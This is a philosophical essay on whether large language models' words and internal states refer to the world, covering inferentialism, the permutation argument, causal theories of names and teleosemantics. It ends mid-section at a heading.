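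Most of the inferences that give "coconut" its role are what Sellars called material inferences, which are good because of what the words mean. An example is the inference from "It is a coconut" to "It grew on a palm". Inferentialists rely on material inferences because logic alone cannot distinguish coconuts from mangoes. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains that a logically valid inference is reliable because it presupposes nothing about the subject matter.

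Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea. Brandom (2018) starts from inference, whereas most philosophers start from representation. He holds that a claim has content because it can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need reasons. In his theory, someone who asserts that a thing is a coconut is committed to its being a fruit, and other speakers keep track of whether the person was entitled to call it a coconut.

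This makes inferentialism less favourable to models than it first appears. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses the same tradition to argue that models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour is not enough to make them participants in giving and asking for reasons. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, allows that models may refer successfully and argues that the remaining problem is commitment and accountability. On Brandom's view, a model could reproduce every inference people make with "coconut" and still lack the social standing that would make those inferences its own.

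### Davidson and McDowell on contact with the world

Donald Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Seeing a coconut fall causes someone to believe that it fell, but on Davidson's view the sensation does not justify the belief. That raises the worry that a coherent set of beliefs might be false throughout. Davidson argued in the 1980s that this is impossible:

1. What people mean and believe is no more than a fully informed interpreter could find out.
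2. An interpreter who doesn't know their language has to start from which sentences they hold true and what in their surroundings causes them to do so.
3. In the simplest cases, the interpreter must take a belief to be about whatever usually causes it. If people assent to a sentence when and only when a coconut falls nearby, it is probably about falling coconuts.
4. So people's simplest beliefs are mostly true, and mistakes are possible only against that background.

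A common objection is that the argument makes beliefs true by changing what they are about. If a brain had always received its signals from a computer, then on Davidson's principles its "coconut" beliefs would be about states of the computer, and most of them would be true.

The same reasoning applies to a text-trained model. A string of text usually causes it to output "A coconut fell," so an interpreter following step 3 would have no obvious reason to take the sentence to be about fruit. In a 1990 essay on the Turing test, Davidson similarly argued that an interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell what a machine means by them, because the interrogator can't observe how its words connect with things.

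Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, holds that a model constructs "a representational world within" and does not refer to the world outside. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that the idea of a separate, sealed-off world makes little sense. The objection draws on another of Davidson's arguments, that we can recognise something as a language only if we can already translate a good deal of it. Fazi replies that Davidson misrepresented his opponents, since Kuhn came to think that frameworks fail to match only in places, which does not prevent communication. A more basic limitation is that Denson's argument shows only that if a model's outputs are genuine language, they concern the world everyone shares. Someone who doubts that the outputs have any meaning will not accept that they are genuine language.

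John McDowell thought Davidson had not shown how even people's beliefs could be about the world. In *Mind and World* (1994), he objected that if the world only causes beliefs and never gives anyone a reason for them, thinking becomes "frictionless spinning in a void". His objection concerned content as well as justification, because he could not see why states that were justified only by one another would be beliefs about anything.

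McDowell proposed that experience already has conceptual content. Someone sees *that* the coconut has fallen, and this is itself a reason to believe it. He wanted to avoid treating raw sensations as reasons, an idea that Sellars had attacked as the "Myth of the Given". A text-trained model has no such experience, though it does face some outside constraint, since it does not choose what a user types. If the user reports that a coconut sank, the model may have to revise an earlier answer. But that makes it answerable to coconuts only if the words of the report already connect with them.

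### Meaning without reference in models

The best-known attempt to apply conceptual role semantics to language models is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They reply to Bender and Koller that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning, and they give counterexamples to that assumption. "Perpetual motion machine" has no possible referent but is meaningful. People can reason about the King of San Francisco, who does not exist. People once used "morning star" and "evening star" without knowing that both refer to Venus.

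A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its meaning depends on how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned an important part of what "postage stamp" means.

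These examples show that meaning is more than reference, but not that words such as "coconut" can do without reference. Two names for Venus can differ in meaning while both being about Venus, and the word "stamp" applies to a glass stamp even if nobody has thought of one. Piantadosi and Hill themselves call reference an "optional" aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, and they accept that the octopus lacks some aspects of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like.

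Their other main claim is that training on text can reveal conceptual roles, because people used their concepts to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also point to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but the structures it predicts often leave a space exactly where one would fit. This is good evidence that a network can recover hidden structure from indirect data, but weaker evidence about reference, since chemists had already settled what AlphaFold's coordinates stood for.

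Piantadosi and Hill also argue that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture or training data, because meaning depends on how the system's internal states relate to one another. This makes the issue partly empirical, which is an advantage over thought experiments. Their further claim that having the right relationships "allows you to determine the reference" is much more doubtful.

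In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose Brandom's theory as the right account of meaning for language models and argue that models generate meaning without referring to an external world. They reject the rival view, that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, partly because they find it counterintuitive that models' outputs would then be meaningless. That reason won't persuade anyone who already doubts that the outputs mean anything.

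Arai and Tsugawa also offer a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training with human feedback. In that training, people compare two replies to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score replies as those people would. It does so by minimising

L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))],

where x is the prompt, y₁ the reply people preferred, y₂ the one they rejected, and r the reward model's score. E is an average over many comparisons, and σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as preferred replies score further above rejected ones. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

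Coconuts affect this formula only through what people prefer to read about them. If every rater believed in phlogiston, replies that explained burning by phlogiston would get the highest scores. So Haugeland's objection to theories that imply a whole community cannot be wrong applies to this one. Arai and Tsugawa themselves acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and how models process language.

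Barenholtz argues in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* that because models produce coherent language without grounding, human language does not work by representing the world either. The conclusion does not follow. A novelist can write a coherent account of a voyage that never happened, but that is no reason to doubt that ships' logs describe real ones.

### The permutation argument

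The main objection to all these views is that relations among words cannot determine what the words refer to. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made the basic point in 1928 against Russell, who had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman observed that any collection with enough members can be given any structure by choosing suitable relations among them. So if we say that the world has a certain structure, but not which relations we mean, we say little more than how many things there are. Hilary Putnam developed a related argument about reference around 1980.

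Let D be the set of things that a language is about, and let I be an interpretation, which assigns each name an object in D and each relation word a set of pairs of objects. A permutation π of D is a rule that sends each object to an object, with no two going to the same one and none left out. Define a new interpretation I* as follows:

- For each name a, I*(a) = π(I(a)).
- For each relation word R, I*(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in I(R)}.

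Take a coconut, a mango and a nail, and the relation "is heavier than". Let π map the coconut to the mango, the mango to the nail and the nail to the coconut.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the coconut" | the coconut | the mango |
| "the mango" | the mango | the nail |
| "the nail" | the nail | the coconut |
| "is heavier than" | (coconut, mango), (coconut, nail), (mango, nail) | (mango, nail), (mango, coconut), (nail, coconut) |

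"The coconut is heavier than the mango" is true on the ordinary interpretation, because the pair (coconut, mango) is on the list. On the permuted interpretation, the sentence is about the pair (mango, nail), which is on the new list, so it is still true. "The nail is heavier than the mango" is false on both interpretations.

Every sentence has the same truth value under I* as under I. A simple sentence aRb is true under I* exactly when (π(I(a)), π(I(b))) is in I*(R), which happens exactly when (I(a), I(b)) is in I(R), that is, when aRb is true under I. Words such as "not" and "and" preserve this agreement because they depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to. "Everything" and "something" preserve it too, because π reaches every object in D.

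If no sentence changes its truth value, an inference that never led from truth to falsehood still never does. Putnam also showed how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible circumstance. So the whole network of inferences involving "coconut" could stay the same even if the word referred to mangoes.

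This is a problem for people as well as models. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether the word means a rabbit or something else that is present whenever a rabbit is. *Concept Alignment* (2024) concludes from Quine's example that people and AI models need a shared conceptual structure, because using the same language is not enough. But the permuted interpretation has the same structure as the ordinary one, so sharing a structure does not solve the problem either.

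Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a version for language models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly have the same weights and outputs.

The example is less plausible than it looks, because English* speakers would produce the same text only if they were interested in very strange relations. They would have to call one thing "heavier" than another whenever the pair appeared on a list like the permuted one above, which has little to do with weight. People who write about coconuts, by contrast, have ordinary reasons to care how heavy they are.

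### What the replies concede

Philosophers generally conclude that something other than the network of inferences keeps "coconut" from referring to mangoes, but they disagree about what it is.

David Lewis thought the world itself helps determine what words refer to. Some properties and relations are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities among things, while others are arbitrary lists. Being heavier is a natural relation, and its permuted counterpart is not. If the correct interpretation is the one that fits people's use of words while assigning the most natural properties, the permuted interpretation is incorrect. On this view, relations among uses do not fix reference by themselves. But speakers don't need contact with the things they refer to, so naturalness could help fix reference for a text-trained model as much as it does for a person.

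Naturalness can't always determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid people call "water" looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Each liquid is a natural kind, and before anyone knew chemistry, the word would have had the same role on both planets. It seems to refer to different liquids because the two communities have been drinking different ones.

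That suggests a causal constraint, on which "coconut" refers to coconuts because coconuts are connected in the right way with people's use of the word. Putnam objected that this only adds more theory, because a permutation can reinterpret "causes" in the sentence "Reference depends on causes" along with everything else. Lewis answered that the constraint requires the causes to be there, not a sentence about them to come out true. This answer seems correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the right inferences are enough. Mandelkern and Linzen, who are optimistic about models, also say in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that inferences are not enough to determine reference.

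Others reply that language is too irregular for anyone to change what its words refer to without being noticed. Suppose "is heavier than" keeps its ordinary meaning and we reassign only the names. Of the six permutations of the three objects, only the one that moves nothing preserves the relation. By contrast, if three people sit at a round table and the only relation is "sits beside", all six permutations preserve it. A real language has thousands of names connected by very uneven relations, so one might expect only one assignment of names to objects to fit.

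Søgaard (2025) replies to Newman in this way in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* He argues that the measure of distance between vectors in a language model is already fixed, and that the relations in a world model must be ones people can interpret, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise appeals to experiments in which the structure of text representations aligns with that of image representations.

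The problem with this reply is that it has to hold the meanings of the relations fixed. In the example, "is heavier than" kept its meaning while the names moved, so that phrase was already grounded. Fixing the distance between two vectors doesn't determine whether it corresponds to a difference in weight, in taste or in how people write about fruit. When a researcher recognises a relation as "being a kind of", the researcher supplies the interpretation. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself. He claims evidence for at least the weak kind.

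Irregularity helps much more when combined with Lewis's proposal. If only natural relations are eligible, a large, irregular network may fit the world in just one way. A model could then have grounded concepts without handling anything, provided its internal structure matches the world and cases like the two liquids are rare.

An inferentialist can deny that reference is a further relation for a theory to explain. On this view, "'Coconut' refers to coconuts" may be just another sentence that English speakers are entitled to assert. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses a similar attitude in the philosopher Charles Parsons, who thinks that questions about the meaning of one's own language end in "acquiescence in our mother tongue". This is a reasonable way to treat words one already uses, but it doesn't help us interpret a model's activations, because they are vectors and not part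 of any language we speak.

### Does a model mean "and" by "and"?

Logical words should be the easiest case for conceptual role semantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière exempted them from their demand for referential grounding, and Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means AND if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. On this view, people mean conjunction by "and" because they follow two rules:

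- From A and B, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

If A and B are claims that can be true or false, and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, the rules are enough to fix the meaning of "and". The first rule ensures that "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and the second ensures that it is true only when both are.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant all of this, and also that models conform to the rules, but they deny that a model means conjunction. The rules are templates, and whether they describe conjunction depends on what fills the blanks. An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, since it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But the numbers may stand for high and low voltage, or a light being on or off, and a circuit that follows the pattern need not be asserting anything.

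The pattern does not even determine which logical operation the gate performs. If an engineer reads 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", the gate computes "and". If the engineer reads 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same gate computes "or", because it outputs "true" whenever at least one input is "true". This is the permutation argument applied to two objects.

Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the roles of TRUE and FALSE belong to the same system and that a network might learn all of them together. They describe Church encoding, which builds logical symbols out of procedures that have no logical meaning to start with. In one standard encoding, TRUE takes two inputs and returns the first, FALSE returns the second, and AND, given p and q, applies p to the inputs q and p. This gives the right answer for all four combinations of TRUE and FALSE. But swapping the labels TRUE and FALSE turns the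 procedure for AND into a procedure for OR, so something outside the system has to determine which labeling is correct.

So Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right that the rules for "and" cannot supply all the content by themselves. They also conclude that a model's "and" is meaningless, but this depends on their premise that the model's sentences express no claims at all. They defend that premise by arguing that models lack the necessary intentions. If "Coconuts float" and "Nails sink" do express claims when a model outputs them, its conformity to the two rules would be good evidence that it means "and" by the word that joins them.

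## Can a model's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text?

If the inferences people make with "coconut" do not determine what it refers to, the word's history might. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people today learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to some who had met him. According to the causal theory of reference, this chain is why they refer to him when they use the name. A language model also got the name from other people, so perhaps its words refer in the same way. This proposal covers the words a model outputs and does not address what its activations are about.

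### The causal theory of names

Saul Kripke set out the theory in his lectures *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, divide it into three parts:

- Someone introduces a name for a thing, by pointing at the thing or by describing it. Kripke called this a baptism.
- The name passes from one speaker to another. Kripke thought that whoever picks it up must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.
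- A later speaker refers to the thing because their use of the name belongs to such a chain.

Kripke illustrated the condition on borrowing with someone who hears people use the name "Napoleon" for the emperor, then gives it to a pet aardvark.

A name can refer to someone because of the name's history, even when the speaker's beliefs fit somebody else. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It said that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. If Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he has plainly said something false about Peano. But on an older theory, a name refers to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, which implies that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and that his text is true.

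The theory also covers words for kinds of things. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam thought such speakers defer to experts. His example of the two planets also suggests that what a word for a kind refers to depends on the word's history.

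### From Luke to a language model

Bender and Koller argue that a model receives only form, and that form does not determine meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model's inputs are words with histories of referential use, and that these histories can determine what the words refer to even if whoever uses the words knows nothing about the histories. For example, a speaker named Luke can use the name "Peano" to refer to Peano even though he is wrong about who Peano was.

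Suppose a model learns from the sentence Luke read and then outputs the same falsehood. Luke has no experience of Peano and hardly any knowledge of him, so these don't explain why his words refer to Peano while letters that ants trace in the sand do not. A model's lack of such experience or knowledge therefore doesn't show that its words are like the ants' letters. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. They do not claim to have shown that models belong to this community too, but they count chatbots' ordinary conversations as some evidence that they do.

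They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into replies. He learns to converse, and one day he writes a sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that he has referred to Peano. This is a good reason to think that a speaker can refer to things without having seen or touched anything. But Izzy is a person, and he clearly wants things, since he pleads in one message to be let out. The example won't persuade someone who thinks that models cannot refer because they have no intentions.

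Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. As Rhee describes the argument, generated text inherits its reference from the training data through a mechanism that sustains reference. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that this strategy is needlessly controversial and prefers an account inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch (2025) defends the Kripkean approach against Green in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. A further reply, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the names a model produces are not part of human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still be true or false.

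The step from names to kind terms matters because "coconut" is a kind term. The theory less clearly extends to the rest of the language, since words like "slowly" and "because" were not introduced by naming a thing. According to Søgaard, Baggio and Murphy accept something like the causal account for certain parts of speech but reject it as a general explanation of reference.

### The intention to use a word as others do

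Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that history helps determine reference. But they object that the argument that models inherit reference leaves out Kripke's condition on borrowing it, which they say models cannot meet.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with words that have more than one history. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would agree that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which of the two words she used, because both have good histories. Similarly, in Britain "There is something in the boot" may be about a car, while in Canada it may be about footwear.

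These intentions do not have to be conscious. On their account, Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and she intends to speak of the animal because the animal concept is the one that leads her to speak. They give three main reasons for thinking that nothing similar happens in a model:

- A model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is in question.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token.
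- A model picks its tokens partly at random. Sita may choose among several ways of saying one thing, but a model's random choices can lead it to contradictory answers.

The first reason is true only of the vector the model starts from. In later layers, the activation for "bat" in a passage about cricket differs from the one in a passage about caves. This resembles having two concepts, either of which can lead to an output. The second reason is subject to Millière and Buckner's warning against confusing a training objective with what the finished model does. The third is true, but it seems to concern what a model is committed to, not whether its words refer. If Luke tossed a coin to decide whether to credit Peano or Gödel, he would still refer to whichever man he named.

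Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke does not meet it. They find it more plausible that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use a word to refer to whatever its history in the community determines. They leave open whether a model can do this, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. That warning is fair, but children also ask for things by name and complain when they get the wrong one. This is a reason to credit them with the intention, and we have no such reason for a freshly pretrained model.

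A current chatbot can do something similar. If a user says that Napoleon is her pet aardvark and asks what he eats, the chatbot will talk about ants and termites, and if she then asks about Waterloo, it will go back to the emperor. It keeps the borrowed use of the name separate from the new one, as Kripke's condition requires of a speaker. Critics can still say that this is only a pattern in its outputs, but they would then have to explain what more Sita's implicit intention involves.

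### Reference without intentions

Cappelen and Dever accept that machines do not intend to preserve reference, and conclude that the theory needs changing. They think philosophers have mistaken accidental features of human communication for requirements. They also think it is a mistake to look for content only in a network's internal computations, comparing this to examining a banknote's threads to find out why it has value.

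Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants. Programmers labelled past applicants "high risk" or "low risk", scored the network's outputs against the labels, and adjusted the network to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training connects its "high risk" output to the property of being high risk, much as a baptism would, although nobody performed one for SmartCredit.

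They admit that this leaves unclear exactly which property the network is connected to. If a programmer mislabels three applicants, the labels fit the property "high risk or one of those three" better than they fit "high risk". The scoring formula may matter too. Suppose one network gives a high-risk applicant a 0.01 probability of being high risk, and another gives 0.001. The Brier score, which squares the errors, penalises them at 1.960 and 1.996, a difference of less than 2%. A logarithmic score penalises them at 2 and 3. The two formulas therefore train networks to avoid different mistakes, and perhaps to track different properties.

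Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This is sensible for a user such as a bank, but it makes the content depend partly on what users want to find out, so it looks like what Haugeland called derivative intentionality.

For names, they adapt the philosopher Gareth Evans's proposal that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but it gradually comes to refer to the newcomer as the villagers learn more about him. Similarly, "Napoleon" in a model's output would refer to the emperor if he was the dominant source of the relevant information in its training data.

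Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that everything has causes, and not every effect represents its cause. A coconut that falls on a keyboard causes letters to appear, but the letters are not about the coconut. This is a serious objection to a purely causal account. The obvious remedy is to require that the system also have the function of carrying information about the cause, but that is a different theory.

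### Libraries and photocopiers

Another account that doesn't require intentions compares a model to a machine that copies text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison into a theory of meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's reference derivative because it depends on the original.

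Models differ from photocopiers in producing sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through simpler programs:

1. A program copies single words at random from its training text. Each word still refers, but even if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string would not be a meaningful sentence, because its arrangement would be a fluke.
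2. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The name comes from one place and the structure of the sentence from another, and both come from people.
3. A language model combines words in far more complicated ways. Lederman and Mahowald argue that its sentences are meaningful if it is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. Their rough test is whether a model trained on intelligible text would reliably output intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would output gibberish. Current models very plausibly pass.

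Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful but deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Since a model trained on their imaginary English\* would produce the same outputs as one trained on English, they conclude that models respond only to statistics.

This objection would also apply to photocopiers. A photocopier responds only to ink and would make the same marks from a page of English\* as from a page of English, but the copy of the English\* page would mean what its author meant. If reference comes from history, identical outputs with different histories should refer to different things. The text in the example is also intelligible to English\* speakers, so the model passes the test in both cases.

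### A name for something new

The comparison with libraries works less well for names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

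The name "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the model could not have inherited this use. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald did not establish how reliably models could do this, but asked what would follow if models could.

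They consider four places where human intentions might supply the missing reference:

- People's feedback during training might supply it. But they expect that a model without such training could coin names too.
- The developers might have intended the outputs to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to be temperatures. But if one team built a model to chat and another built an identical one to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first could coin a name.
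- The user might intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever the description fits. But a program that generates prompts at random might happen to produce the same request.
- Readers might supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but it has to explain why a sentence that the wind blows into sand does not become meaningful when someone reads it.

Kripke's theory suggests another answer, because it allows people to introduce a name with a description. "The French monarchy" and "the Committee of Public Safety" could have inherited their reference in the ordinary way, and the model could have used them to pick someone out. This explains only part of the case, because the description is loose. Robespierre's ally Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined with him. If the name refers to Robespierre and not Saint-Just, that is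 presumably because something in the model connected the description with Robespierre. That connection depends on what the model's internal states represent, which we can't learn from the history of its words.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model may have intended the name for Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An intention would explain both the original description and how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness can reject this conclusion.

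### Borrowing grounding without having it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already connected their words with the world.

They compare two routes from a question to an answer. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person in situation h could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound if

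P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

If reliable texts support only "coconuts float" and "coconuts grow on palms", and the model's output adds "coconuts grow underground", the condition fails. Floridi and colleagues call any such failure a hallucination. Their diagram also has an arrow from people to the world, representing perception and action, but none from the model to the world. They write that "inheritance is not possession", and compare the model to the raven in Edgar Allan Poe's poem that repeats "Nevermore".

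The mathematics clearly defines one kind of error, but it does not support the conclusion about grounding, because the arrow is missing from the diagram only by assumption. Luke has no such arrow to Peano either, and Floridi and colleagues list reading among the ways a person connects "Paris" with the city. They need to explain why reading can make this connection for people but not for models.

They could say that Luke's reading works because he has already grounded other words through perception, as Harnad proposed. This is reasonable, though it implies that Izzy does not refer to Peano. But they also deny that cameras or robot bodies would ground a model's words, because such systems process representations and lack experience. This seems to replace the question of reference with one about consciousness.

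Floridi and colleagues disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen less than it first appears. They allow that a model's outputs may be grounded, "but not by the LLM". A defender of inherited reference can accept this, since Luke did nothing to ground "Peano" either.

### Which premises divide the parties?

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. Inferential meaning here is a matter of relations among pieces of text.

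| Position | What models have | Where any reference comes from | Some defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaning | Nowhere | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Inferential meaning only | Nowhere | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Inferential meaning and reference | The match between internal structure and the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Inferential meaning and reference | Chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch |
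| 5 | Inferential meaning, with reference only in chatbots | Training on people's feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

The first two positions disagree about whether relations among words count as meaning, and Søgaard suspects that this disagreement is partly about how to use the word "meaning". Moving from the second position to the third requires accepting that a sufficiently rich match with the world can establish reference.

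The third and fourth positions differ on whether what a model has learned matters. Søgaard imagines two models that learn from the same text to complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance link between Benny and doors. Both have the same causal connection to the text, so the fourth position gives no reason to say that the first model understands better. It would even credit understanding to a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops. These are good objections to a theory of understanding but weaker ones to a theory of reference, because Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

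Against the fifth position, Søgaard supposes that a pretrained model is so good that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the pretrained model, yet the fifth position implies that only the chatbot's words would refer. He finds this absurd. Externalists should not find it absurd, because they already accept that two identical speakers on Putnam's two planets refer to different liquids. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history.

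Søgaard prefers a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. He suggests that internal structure may fix the reference of colour words, while chains of communication fix the reference of names. This is plausible, and it would mean that no single experiment could show whether a model's words refer.

### The sailor's parrot

Suppose a parrot learns to say "coconut" from a sailor. Like "coconut" in a model's output, the parrot's word comes from people who had dealings with coconuts. If a word on an accidental photocopy refers, it is hard to see why the parrot's word does not. If the parrot's word does refer, a model's words can too, but only in the same sense. Anyone who claims that the model's words refer but the parrot's does not must name a further condition, such as an intention to use the word as others do, and show that the model meets it.

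A model does far more with the word "coconut" than a parrot does, but the word's causal history does not explain the difference. Rhee similarly argues that a causal chain may connect a model's word to its referent without explaining how the inherited reference guides the model's behaviour.

Inheriting a word's reference also doesn't make a speaker responsive to changes in the thing named. If a disease turned every coconut blue, "coconut" in a model's output would still refer to coconuts, but the model would go on describing them as brown until it received a report of the change. Luke also depends on other people's reports about Peano, but he can go to a library and check them.

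## Can training give a model's internal states the job of representing the world?

People used the word "coconut" to talk about coconuts long before any model learned it, but nobody has ever used a model's activations to talk about anything. If the activations are about coconuts, something other than past use has to explain why. Teleosemantics, an influential theory from the philosophy of biology, holds that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

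### The frog and the pellet

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. The reason is that animals have hearts today only because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as the dominant view of biological functions.

Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to states that carry information. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. In the past, frogs whose cells fired at flies ate better than frogs whose cells fired at shadows. Firing at flies therefore explains why frogs have these cells, so cells that fire at a pellet misrepresent it. The frog's ancestry supplies the standard that is missing on Haugeland's account, and the frog need not understand or care about that standard.

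This also explains how a state can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a rabbit bolts at a hundred rustles in the grass, and foxes cause only three of them. The wind causes most of its alarms, but rabbits have an alarm because of foxes. A false alarm does a rabbit very little harm, while missing a fox could kill it. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise note that it may be beneficial for a predator detector to produce many false positives.

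A state that carries information represents something only if something uses that information. As Cojocariu points out, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they represent it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau holds that how monkeys respond to an alarm call determines what the call means.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's cells represent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), report the philosopher Karen Neander's view that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Williams follows Nicholas Shea, who thinks the states represent flies, or food, because that is what these objects have usually been. Responding to a small, dark, moving pellet would therefore be an error on Shea's view but not on Neander's. The same choice arises for a text-trained model, because its states respond only to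 text but training might have kept them for a reason that lies beyond the text.

### Two conditions

In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system's internal states have referential grounding if they meet two conditions:

- They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to something in the world.
- A history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

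The informational condition can be met indirectly, through a long chain of steps between a state and the thing it represents. Most people who talk about enriched uranium learned about it from others and have never been near any. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models are in a similar position, because people's interactions with the world have shaped how they write. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

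Williams objected that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near. On a common definition, a state *s* carries information about a fact *p* if *p* is more probable given *s*, or P(*p* | *s*) > P(*p*). By that definition, a model can still have information about coconuts, since people write "coconuts float" much more often than "coconuts sink" because coconuts do float. So the objection seems strong against the claim that a model's states register the presence of coconuts, but much weaker against the claim that they carry information about what coconuts are like.

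Since every effect carries information about its causes, most of the dispute is about selection.

### Fine-tuning towards accuracy

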